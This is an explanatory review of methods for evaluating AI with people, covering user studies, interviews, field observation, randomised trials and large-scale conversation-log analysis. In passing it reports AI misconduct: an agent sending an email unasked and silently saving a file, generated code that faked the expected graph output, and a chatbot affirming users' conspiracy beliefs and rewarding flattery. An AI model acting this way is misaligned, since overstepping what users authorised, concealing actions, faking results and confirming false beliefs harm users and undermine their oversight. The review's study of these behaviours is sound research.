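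"Accuracy" here means agreement with the answers that earlier crowdworkers preferred. With the ordinary view, participants disagreed with those crowdworkers on almost four pairs in ten. If they disagreed because they had read carelessly or lost track, DxHF helped them express their real preferences, but if they simply had different tastes, moving them closer to the earlier crowdworkers was no improvement. The larger gain among uncertain people fits the first explanation, but the study can't rule out the second. Shi and colleagues also say the tool isn't suited to judging tone or style, so a developer who used it for everything might collect feedback that neglects both.

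The experiment is evidence for DxHF, not for the reference model, which Shi published later and did not test. A test of the model would have to compare interfaces made by designers who used it with those made by designers who didn't.

*SPEAR* is also a proposal and reports no study with participants. It adds adaptation and recalibration to the three kinds of alignment that Terry and colleagues distinguished. Adaptation is what an agent should carry forward from earlier tasks, and recalibration is how people update their expectations of the agent. For example, a traveller whose company account has expired might tell an agent to charge a personal card "this time". The agent suggests the same card for the next trip, the traveller accepts because it is easy, and soon the traveller is regularly paying work expenses up front. *SPEAR* suggests that the agent should mention when the company account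 is available again and offer to switch back. Researchers could test this by giving only half the participants the reminder and later asking everyone which card they had wanted to use.

*Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) proposes letting users see and correct how an AI has interpreted a request, so that they don't have to ask for one new output after another. For example, a user who imagines bold shapes and few words might ask for a poster that appeals more to a five-year-old and get bright cartoons. The user could then see how the AI had interpreted "appealing" and correct that. The paper supports the proposal with theories of how people form concepts and with worked examples.

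*DoubleAgents* comes closest to testing proposals of this kind, since its users could read and edit the agent's policies. But participants used all its features together, so the study can't show which ones helped.

### What participants add to benchmarks

In a user study, participants can work out what counts as success as they go, whereas a benchmark's designers have to decide this in advance. One participant in the *DoubleAgents* study said that simulated speakers who asked for funding or a new date "forced me to think about how I would handle that". A fixed answer key could not have included this participant's policy, because the participant had not yet formed one. User studies can also record the effort behind a good result, such as the hours some people spent arguing with an AI companion.

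*PRISM-X* tested whether simulated users, which are cheaper than real ones, could provide the same information. GPT-4o played each participant, using the person's background and written preferences. The simulated users ranked the four models in almost the same overall order as real people did. But even after reading a participant's conversations, GPT-4o identified that person's favourite only 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When it held the conversations itself, the figure fell to 32.3%. Simulation may therefore be good enough for choosing one model for a large population, but it is a poor substitute for asking individuals what they want.

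Benchmarks are still better for comparing many models on identical tasks, and researchers can rerun them whenever a new model appears, whereas the *DoubleAgents* study would need new participants each time.

### Later judgment and other people

A common objection to all these studies is that they measure what pleases users in the moment. The *PRISM-X* results partly support this objection, since people rewarded flattery in conversations that lasted only minutes, and the study did not examine how months of flattery might affect them.

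*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a standard called reflective endorsement, which is met if a person still supports what happened when they look back on it later. This handles the simple case of an evening that someone enjoyed at the time and regretted the next day. But someone has to choose when to ask, and the answer can depend on that choice. A harder problem is that the system may have changed the person by then. Someone who has come to depend on an AI companion may sincerely endorse the months that made them dependent. Endorsement therefore seems necessary but not sufficient for alignment over time.

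*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) proposes asking people to judge an output twice, once when they receive it and again after they have seen its consequences. A manager might like a blunt AI-drafted email at first but think less of it after a colleague complains. People's general principles may change less than their judgments of particular outputs. In *PRISM-X*, returning participants were shown what they had written in 2023, and 92% said it still reflected their preferences. But it is easy to agree with one's own past principles, and only about a third of the original participants returned.

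Asking users again does not help other affected people who were never asked. Kirk and colleagues note in the PRISM paper that some preferences conflict with other people's interests, and recommend making disagreements visible before averaging preferences. Recruiting a wider range of raters helps when they represent the people a system will affect. It helps less with an agent that acts for one person, because that agent affects the people who receive its messages. In the *DoubleAgents* deployments, the recipients were the 27 invited speakers. The researchers report what the organisers thought of the agent's reminders, but could have learned more by also asking the speakers whether the reminders felt pushy.

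## Interviews, diaries and workplace observation

Interviews can reveal problems that researchers didn't think to include in a questionnaire. For example, if a speaker in the *DoubleAgents* study had found the agent's reminders pushy, an interviewer could have asked which reminders and why.

Qualitative researchers work mainly with what people say, write and do rather than with scores. Interviews can reveal people's reasons, but they depend on memory and candour. In a diary study, participants write about events soon after they happen, so they rely less on memory. Observers can also catch things that participants miss. For *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), researchers watched 20 professionals think aloud while using AI agents for a data-science task, predicting attrition. Given a single prompt, the agents defined attrition using the same variables they then used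 to predict it, so their predictions looked accurate but meant little. Participants who didn't notice this error could not have told an interviewer about it.

### From interviews to themes

Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, studied why people keep using LLMs they distrust. They surveyed graduate students at a US university by email, then chose 36 to interview, aiming for a balance of native and non-native English speakers. This is purposive sampling, which means choosing people for what they can reveal about the question rather than at random. The team stopped recruiting at saturation, when further interviews bring up no new themes.

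The research team used thematic analysis to study the transcripts. Two researchers labelled passages with codes such as "hallucination" (an LLM's invention of false information) and settled disagreements by discussion. The whole team then looked for patterns across the codes and found a repeating cycle in which a failure alerts the user to a risk, the user takes precautions, and the user then finds reasons to accept the remaining risk.

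One doctoral student had let ChatGPT write so much statistical code that they forgot how to set up a basic table of data. They once spent two hours prompting it for help with an operation without success, then learned the operation from documentation and videos in 30 minutes. Soon afterwards they found that a graph never changed when the data did, because the AI had added a function that generated the expected result. After that, they used ChatGPT only as a last resort. A questionnaire might have recorded the drop in trust, but not its cause or what the student did next.

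Interviews are much weaker evidence of how common something is. In this study, 16 of the 21 native English speakers mentioned that their thinking or skills were deteriorating, compared with 4 of the 15 non-native speakers. This difference may not mean that native speakers worry about it more, because interviewers follow up different remarks with different people, and someone may say less in a second language or not think of a worry during the interview.

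### Trust in a chatbot and in the app around it

Landerberg, Flatmo and Said used a method close to a diary in *Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026). In 2024 they asked 27 young adults from Sweden and Norway to spend four weeks chatting however they liked with My AI, the chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat. Participants answered open-ended questions online after a week, midway through and at the end, and 25 completed all three rounds.

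Most participants found My AI helpful for everyday purposes, and one was delighted with its carbonara recipe, but many would not rely on it for facts they couldn't check. Those who treated it as a search tool were often disappointed by its mistakes, while those who treated it as a chat partner were more forgiving of similar ones.

Participants also judged My AI by the company behind it. Some found it easier to talk to because it was in an app they already used. Others saw Snapchat as a business that wanted their data. One complained that the chatbot kept sending adverts and took this to mean it was "all about earning money". Nearly all were unsure what happened to their conversations, and many limited what they told it. A person could therefore trust My AI to help with dinner but not to keep a secret, for reasons that had little to do with how good its answers were. This fits Gulati and Oliver's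 comparison of a chatbot to a salesperson, whose employer's aims matter as much as their skill.

The surveys asked about privacy, risk and the Snapchat platform, so the prominence of privacy in these answers is weaker evidence of concern about it. Participants may have thought little about their data until they read the question. Because the surveys were written, the researchers also couldn't ask immediate follow-up questions about what the adverts were for.

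Over the four weeks, some participants grew more comfortable with My AI and others more critical. An average trust score could have stayed flat despite both changes. Nobody described a strong bond with the chatbot, and several said they would stop using it. But the participants were mostly new to My AI and had joined at the request of the researchers or their acquaintances, so people who had chosen it as a companion might have given very different accounts.

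### Letting an agent send the email

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) gave 20 computer science undergraduates five tasks to complete with OpenClaw, an agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. Each session lasted about 45 minutes and used invented documents and a test email account. After each task, students rated the agent from 1 to 5 and described the most confusing or risky part.

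| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which assignment file to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Students were fairly comfortable letting the agent search, compare and plan, but all 20 objected that it had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret, meaning dissatisfaction with an agent for acting beyond what the user would have authorised, even if it did the job well.

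The task was to write and send an email, so that description doesn't quite fit. One student admitted telling the agent to send it, but still thought it should have waited in case they wanted to add or remove something. The student had authorised sending an email before seeing the draft, and permission given in advance may not cover what the agent then writes.

The researchers inferred regret from the ratings and comments rather than asking about it directly. Some of the comments answered a question about what was risky, which invites people to name a worry. The email also had the lowest success rating, so some of the lost trust may reflect the email's quality. The study also doesn't establish that students cared more about whether an action could be undone than about how much was at stake. The assignment check had the highest stakes, but the agent only identified the file and left the student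 to submit it. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate which property of the email task made the difference.

The comments also showed a problem that was not visible in the ratings. The schedule task scored 3.85 for trust, close to the file search, yet eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file to their folder. One wrote that it "failed to mention" doing so.

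Afterwards, nine students said they would use the agent only for low-risk personal tasks, and seven said they would use it for many everyday ones. The researchers had assigned the tasks, so these answers are the only evidence of what the students would choose to hand over. Usage records are a better way to find out whether people keep checking an agent once they use it routinely.

### An eye-screening system in Thai clinics

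Researchers study AI use in workplaces because equipment, rules and other people affect it in ways that a laboratory session leaves out. The classic example is *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020). Over eight months, Google researchers and their partners visited 11 clinics in Thailand, where they observed and interviewed nurses who were screening people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness.

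Thailand had about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images away, and a result could take up to ten weeks. Google's system could in principle produce one in less than ten minutes, with over 90% accuracy.

The developers had set the system to reject photographs below a certain quality so that it would not misread them. Nurses often worked in poor light and screened dozens of patients an hour, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their images. Patients whose images it rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which could mean a long trip and lost wages. Nurses tried to get images accepted by retaking or editing them, and were frustrated when the system rejected an image in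 which they could see no sign of disease.

The system also had to upload each image over the internet. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic could screen only ten of them in the first two hours.

Lighting, internet connections and referral rules seem to explain the reported problems better than distrust of AI does, though the researchers did not measure how much each obstacle mattered. Some nurses hoped to learn from the system, and several wanted to use its results to support their own readings when doctors dismissed them. "They don't believe us," one told Beede and colleagues. A trust questionnaire might have found favourable attitudes even in a clinic where the queue had barely moved.

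The fieldwork also changed how patients were referred during the trial. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, reports that the team stopped sending every patient with a rejected image to a specialist. Instead, eye specialists first reviewed the image with the patient's medical records to check that the trip was necessary.

An accuracy study could not have replaced these visits. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, tested the technology on 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. It was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease, compared with 93.5% for the specialists who checked its readings, and it caught more of the cases (91.4% against 84.8%). The study provides strong evidence about the readings, which Beede's interviews could not, but little about how long people queued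 or how many made a journey they didn't need.

Okolo (2020), in *AI in the "Real World"*, argues that research on the clinics' routines should have come before the system arrived, because nurses and patients could have warned the developers about problems. The argument is convincing for dim rooms and slow connections, which a visitor could have found without any AI, but less so for how nurses would respond to a rejected image, which might have been hard to predict before they had a working system.

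Beede's team interviewed nurses and technicians, so we know patients' views mainly secondhand. Beede told MIT Technology Review that patients didn't much care whether a human or an AI read their images, and cared more about what the experience would be like. This account may understate the concerns of patients who lost a day's pay.

### Who has to answer for the result

Unlike the nurses, who could turn to specialists, a person who uses a chatbot in a small business often has to answer for its output alone. In *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 workers from 21 small and medium-sized businesses in Kenya and Nigeria. The workers usually found it harder to make a draft fit to show a client, which the researchers call release work, than to produce the draft. They checked drafts against professional standards, looked for real sources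 when the AI's references failed, and did not use AI for some tasks.

Workers also repaired AI drafts that didn't suit the local context. The tools lacked information about local institutions, handled local languages and accents poorly, and produced unconvincing images of African people. Workers rewrote the text, supplied local sources or switched tools, and gave up when repairs took more effort than they were worth.

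A trust score would miss much of this, since a worker may trust a draft and still check every line because the client will blame the worker for any mistake. The interviews date from 2023. Newer tools may make fewer of these errors, but clients will probably still hold workers responsible.

People can also feel obliged to use AI. In Viana's study, 25 of the 36 students described losing trust in LLMs, yet 35 still used them. Viana and colleagues conclude that continued use is a form of compliance, sustained by unseen work such as checking and concealment. That conclusion seems too strong, because 17 students justified their use by institutional demands but 29 said that it was efficient. Many students may feel pressure to use a tool and also find that it saves them time.

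Sometimes people reject AI advice for good reasons unrelated to its accuracy. *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025) reports interviews with logistics experts, some of whom had used an AI planning system since its introduction. They overrode decisions they knew to be correct to protect their colleagues' well-being. In a reliance experiment, this would count as under-reliance. The interviewees also included truck drivers, whose work is presumably affected by the plans, so this study comes closer than most to including the views of people subject to a system's decisions.

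Interviewers can miss uses of AI that people would rather hide. According to *Configuration Work* (2025), many workers conceal or play down their use of LLMs when asked, especially if their employer discourages it. Viana's team tried to avoid this problem by asking students how their friends and peers used LLMs. Students may answer more candidly about others, but their answers can also include gossip.

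### Judging a study of 20 or 30 people

Qualitative researchers aim for transferability rather than statistical representation, which means describing the people and the setting in enough detail for readers to judge whether the findings would apply elsewhere. This is their reply to the usual objection that a few dozen people, often volunteers or the researchers' own contacts, can't represent everyone who uses AI. For example, a hospital manager in another country who reads the Thai study can check the lighting and internet connection in their own clinic, and doesn't need to know how common bad lighting is in clinics worldwide.

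Transferability is one of four criteria that Yvonna Lincoln and Egon Guba proposed in the 1980s. The others are credibility (whether the account fits what participants experienced), dependability (whether the researchers worked consistently and documented what they did) and confirmability (whether the conclusions come from the data rather than the researchers' preferences). A reader can check whether observation supports what people said, whether the researchers report cases that don't fit, and whether they explain how they got from quotations to themes. For example, Viana's team did not exclude the one student who didn't use LLMs, and published their full list of codes.

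Some teams also report how often two analysts chose the same code, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of passages on which they agreed and p_e is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. Pochampally and colleagues report 91% agreement and a kappa of 0.84, which implies chance agreement of about 44%. The two analysts used the codes in much the same way, but that doesn't show that "regret" was the right word for what students felt. Landerberg and colleagues left out such statistics because they regard coding as interpretation.

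Researchers can't appeal to transferability to support claims about people in general. Pochampally and colleagues expect their findings to hold for other groups, and suggest that less technical users would want at least as much control. It is also plausible that these users would want less control, because they may not realise what an agent with access to their email can do. A sample of twenty students from one department can't show which is right. The team reached saturation after 12 students, but that only suggests that similar students would have raised similar concerns.

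Interviews also fail when the selection of participants excludes the people whose reasons matter most. *Context Collapse* (2026), a study of barriers to adopting generative AI at work, interviewed 15 professionals chosen partly because they used it often. They can describe the obstacles they overcame, but not the ones that made others give up. Interviewing more people doesn't necessarily solve this. *The Fabricated Front* (2026) draws on 1,250 interview transcripts collected by Anthropic, but workers with the most to hide may still have been the least likely to take part.

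## Randomised trials in everyday use

Interviews can show why a student keeps using a chatbot they distrust, but not how the student would have fared without it. Researchers run randomised trials to estimate that. They assign people or tasks to conditions at random, which tends to even out other differences between the groups, including traits nobody thought to measure. A clear difference in results therefore probably comes from the condition.

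One-hour experiments also use random assignment, but loneliness and working habits are unlikely to change in an hour. Over days or weeks, the novelty of the AI wears off, and people use it for their own problems and live with the consequences. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) adds that field experiments leave people freer to use the tools as they like.

The extra time creates problems. As in a panel survey, some participants leave, and a chatbot will look harmless if the people it upsets are the ones who quit. Others don't stick to what the researchers assigned. Suppose a hospital gives half its doctors software that saves its users 20 minutes a day, but only 60% of them open it. If researchers compare everyone by assigned group (an intention-to-treat analysis), the average saving is 12 minutes. This measures the average gain from offering the software, but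 understates the gain for doctors who use it. Leaving out the doctors who never opened it would not solve the problem, because the remaining doctors might be keener or busier than those in the other group.

A company may also update its AI model during the study, so that participants use two different models under the same name. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the same model throughout, but that model may be out of date when they publish.

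### Four weeks with a chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 981 people exchanged over 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers were from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model ran the chatbot. Participants had to use it for at least five minutes a day.

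The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three interaction modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three conversation types (open-ended, non-personal or personal). This made nine groups of about 109 people. Every participant counted in both the comparison of modes and the comparison of conversation types, so each mode had about 327 people. The team measured loneliness, social interaction with real people, emotional dependence on AI, and problematic use of AI.

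Neither the mode nor the conversation type significantly affected any of the four outcomes, although the conversations differed between conditions. But participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

The first result is experimental because the researchers decided who got which chatbot. If people with the engaging voice had ended up much lonelier, little else could have explained it. The second is correlational because participants decided how long to talk. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, but there are at least two other explanations. People who were growing lonelier may have turned to the chatbot for company, or something else, such as losing a job, may have made some people lonely and given them more time to chat. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start would not rule out either explanation, since someone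 can lose a job in the second week. To test whether heavy use does harm, researchers could randomly assign the amount of use, for instance by giving some people a daily limit.

Participants who trusted the chatbot more tended to show more emotional dependence and problematic use. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that lowering trust would reduce either.

The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it could not have detected an increase in loneliness that was the same across all nine versions. It could also have missed small differences, because with 327 people per mode and no other adjustments, the margin of error for a difference between two modes is about 0.15 standard deviations either way. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled completed the study, so the results describe people willing to talk to a chatbot every day for a month, and some of those it suited least may have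 dropped out.

The choice of analysis also mattered. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reported some differences between conditions after adjusting for how long people used the chatbot. This in effect compares people with similar usage, which can undo the benefit of random assignment. Suppose the engaging voice has no effect on loneliness but is so entertaining that even cheerful people talk to it for an hour, while only lonely people type for an hour. Among people who used the chatbot for an hour, the voice would then seem to reduce loneliness. Comparing people by assigned condition alone avoids this problem.

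Guingrich and Graziano (2025) ran a smaller trial that included a group without a chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, they assigned 183 people to either a companion chatbot or word games for 21 days and found no significant effect on social health or relationships. People who saw the chatbot as more human-like reported that it affected their relationships more, but this link may not be causal because the trial did not randomise how human-like people found the chatbot.

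### How developers misjudged their speed

Fang's trial randomly assigned people to conditions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, randomly assigned tasks instead, so that each participant worked both with and without AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes this trial of 16 software developers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. Between February and June 2025, the developers listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks and were paid $150 an hour.

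The researchers calculated the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

A negative S means that AI saved time.

| Source of the estimate | Effect of allowing AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecasting | 39% less |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecasting | 38% less |
| The developers, before the tasks | 24% less |
| The developers, after the study | 20% less |
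| Measured result | 19% more |

The 95% confidence interval for the measured result was 2% to 39% more time. The raw difference was larger, at 34%. Judging by the developers' forecasts, the tasks with AI allowed were by chance somewhat harder, and the main analysis corrected for this.

The developers could judge time to some extent. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated at about 0.6 with how long the tasks took, and the measured result relies on the times they reported for each task. But they misjudged the difference AI made. A developer who has just finished a task with AI knows roughly how long it took, but has to imagine how long it would have taken without AI. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which could make the work feel faster than it was.

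The researchers used screen recordings to check whether developers followed the assignment. In the recordings they examined, developers did not use AI in 16.4% of the tasks where they could have, and 54 recordings showed three cases of forbidden use. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they were not accepting its output uncritically. They spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up that output.

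The slowdown is a historical result, since developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than current models. They also worked on large projects they knew very well, and Becker and colleagues warned at the time against applying the result to other settings or later systems. The more lasting finding is that people can be wrong even about whether a tool saves them time.

### Developers who would not work without AI

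METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR no longer trusted the trial's design. Allowing AI cut completion time by an estimated 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero effect, running from 38% less time to 9% more for returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for new ones.

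Many developers now refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they withheld some tasks for the same reason. One compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to Uber. Another completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

Leaving tasks out of a trial can hide a real effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time on three of them but makes no difference to the other seven. The true saving is 15%. If the developer keeps those three out of the trial, the measured saving is zero, even if the other seven are assigned at random. Random assignment makes the comparison fair only for the tasks and people that enter the trial.

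METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found some support for this. The estimated speedup was 6% overall but 12% on tasks developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The refusals are weaker evidence, because the developers in the first trial also believed AI was speeding them up. METR had also cut pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

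By then, more developers were using agents. Developers often worked on something else while an agent was running, so it was also unclear how much time to count for each task.

Surveys avoid the need to take AI away from people. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but median estimates of how much it raised the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Both can be true if people use AI to make quick extras, such as a dashboard, that they would otherwise have skipped. METR's own staff, many of whom presumably knew about the earlier misjudgements, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. The other groups may have been exaggerating, or METR's staff may have become too sceptical.

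Another solution is to give everyone AI and vary which one they get. In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a model-training program using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 matched the Opus group's eight-hour results after about 4.4 hours, a speedup of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, and because everyone had the same task, nobody could withhold one. But the pilot compares a newer model with an older one, not AI with no AI, and a single assigned task is less like everyday work than the developers' own bug reports were.

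### Clinicians and an AI that checks their notes

A trial that measures only performance can leave unclear how people used the AI's advice. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* describes a workplace experiment in which highly skilled agents did slightly worse with AI. They may have relied on it too much or failed to adapt its output to what they already knew.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues measured both the results and what clinicians did with the advice. They studied clinical officers, who diagnose and treat patients after a three-year diploma, in 16 Kenyan clinics. From April to July 2025, 52 officers used a records system in which GPT-4o checked their notes and raised alerts, and 51 used the same system without it. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. The researchers randomised officers rather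 than patients because an officer who had learned something from an alert would still know it when treating the next patient.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose officer had AI and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups of patients were distributed differently across clinics. At one clinic, 329 of 353 patients saw an officer with AI, while at another 90 of 675 did.

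Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits found that officers with AI more often recorded an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. An earlier study of the same tool, covering nearly 40,000 visits, reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors (Devex, *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*). Better decisions may not visibly reduce treatment failure, since many patients recover whatever the officer decides. Some benefits also fall outside a 14-day window. One officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed.

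To study reliance, experts reviewed 1,000 of the most serious alerts. They rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the officer's decision unjustified in 716 cases.

These totals point to under-reliance. Even if the unjustified decisions included all 195 fully followed alerts, in the other 521 the officer followed the advice only partly or not at all. At most 82 of those 521 alerts could have been ones that the experts had not rated safe. So in at least 439 cases, an officer did not fully follow advice that the experts had rated safe, and the experts saw no good reason for it. The officers may have had reasons that the records didn't show, such as a patient who could not afford a test.

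The researchers did not randomly assign officers to follow or ignore alerts, so the reliance figures can't show whether fuller use of the advice would have prevented treatment failures. The figures also don't show whether officers ignored good advice because they distrusted the tool or because the waiting room was full.

### Effects beyond the person in the trial

Trials of this kind can test some questions about social impact, such as whether a chatbot makes its users lonelier, whether AI changes how long people work, and whether it harms people directly in a user's care. The Kenyan patients never used the software, but each saw a particular officer, so the researchers could trace effects on them. Fang's team, by contrast, asked participants how much they socialised, but not whether their friends felt neglected.

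Most effects on other people are harder to trace because they cross from one group to the other. In Kenya, Agweyu and colleagues excluded 306 patients who had seen officers from both groups. Officers could also share what they had learned with colleagues at the same clinic, which would make the groups more alike and make the tool look less useful.

Giving AI to everyone can also have a different effect from giving it to a few people. If a trial gave half of a town's job applicants a chatbot to improve their letters, that half might get more interviews than the other half. If every applicant had the chatbot, the advantage could disappear, because there would be no more jobs than before. Employers might also stop relying on letters, but a trial with a few hundred applicants would be too small to cause that change.

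When individuals become more productive, their organisation's output may not rise as much. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, without random assignment. Coding became more productive, but output did not rise to match. With agents, the delay moved to code review, where colleagues took longer and asked for more revisions. An experiment that timed only the programmers would have measured the gain in coding but not the slower reviews.

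Researchers sometimes study a single institution closely instead. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a team spent 11 weeks reviewing the AI company's internal data and staff surveys and interviewing about 15 employees. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its previous pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. It could not compare Anthropic with an otherwise identical company without AI, so the 80% figure depends on judgement in a way that the result of a randomised trial does not.

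Researchers can come closer to measuring institutional effects by randomising whole clinics, schools or towns, so that colleagues and neighbours share a condition. This takes far more people and money. If the Kenyan team had randomised clinics, it would have compared eight clinics with eight others, and one unusually good or bad clinic could have changed the result. This approach doesn't work for a national labour market, because workers in one half compete with workers in the other.

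## Records of real use

A trial with a few hundred people will probably miss something that happens in one conversation in a thousand. The companies that run chatbots and agents have records of millions of conversations, enough to find such rare events and estimate how often they occur. These records also show people using AI on tasks they chose themselves. But analysts usually can't question those people, so they have to infer beliefs, motives and consequences from text and clicks.

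### How to study a million conversations

No team can read a million conversations, and many users would object if one tried. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio, a tool from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. Clio lets AI models do the reading, so that staff see only totals and summaries. The study had five steps:

1. The team drew 1,499,397 conversations at random from one week of consumer use of Claude in December 2025.
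2. A small model discarded conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233.
3. A larger model read each remaining conversation and rated it "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe" on several qualities, following written definitions.
4. A model described the relevant behaviour in each conversation, software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group without long quotations.
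5. To validate the ratings, the team compared the larger model's ratings with a person's on 50 other conversations, which users had submitted with feedback.

The person rated each of the 50 conversations on seven qualities, giving 350 ratings. The model gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. A model that rated everything "mild" would also be within one level of every rating except "severe", so the 96% figure is less impressive than it sounds. The team also checked the screening step on 5,000 conversations and found that it wrongly discarded about 12% of those the larger model would have rated moderate or severe.

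Validation is harder still when people disagree about the right label. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) used a model to label whether users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot had completed their task. Two people who labelled the same sample agreed on only 62% of conversations (a kappa of 0.25), and the model's labels matched one person's on 52% and the other's on 39%. The model often labelled a conversation "incomplete" when the user had no real task and had only said "Hi". Hicke and Tomlinson therefore treated the label as a rough sign of how concrete a task was.

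### Conversations that could lead people astray

Sharma and colleagues studied how often Claude might reduce people's control over their own beliefs and choices. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system might convince this person that the forest is only degraded scrubland, pressure them into ranking economic needs above the environment when they don't really believe that, or write a public comment for them that misstates their position.

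The study looked for the potential for each of these three outcomes:

- Reality distortion potential arises when the AI could give someone false beliefs. In some severe cases, Claude answered "CONFIRMED" to users who believed that relatives or government agencies were conspiring against them.
- Value judgment distortion potential arises when someone hands moral judgments to the AI, for example by repeatedly asking whether a partner is a bad person and accepting the verdict.
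- Action distortion potential arises when someone hands over decisions or actions that depend on their values. Some users had Claude write every message of a courtship, including instructions to "wait 3-4 hours" before sending one.

Of the three, reality distortion potential was the most common at the severe level, occurring in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind varied by topic, reaching about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but less than 1% of those about software development.

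The severe rates are less certain than the size of the sample suggests. A rate of 0.076% is about 1,140 conversations, roughly 1% of those that passed the screening. If the model wrongly rated just 0.5% of the screened conversations as severe, nearly half of the 1,140 would be false alarms, and a check on 50 conversations can't rule out an error rate that low. Sharma and colleagues say their method doesn't give high-precision estimates. They also calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 involving severe reality distortion potential. That figure illustrates the possible scale, but it applies Claude's rate to a hypothetical chatbot, and they expect rates to differ between companies.

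### Potential and actual harm

These percentages measure the potential for disempowerment, not how many people were harmed. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to a doctor's position. A doctor controls a patient's prescriptions and shapes how the patient understands their own health, so the potential exists even if the doctor always acts as the patient would want. Similarly, if a person asks Claude whether to leave a partner and gets a firm answer, the potential exists even if the person ignores the answer.

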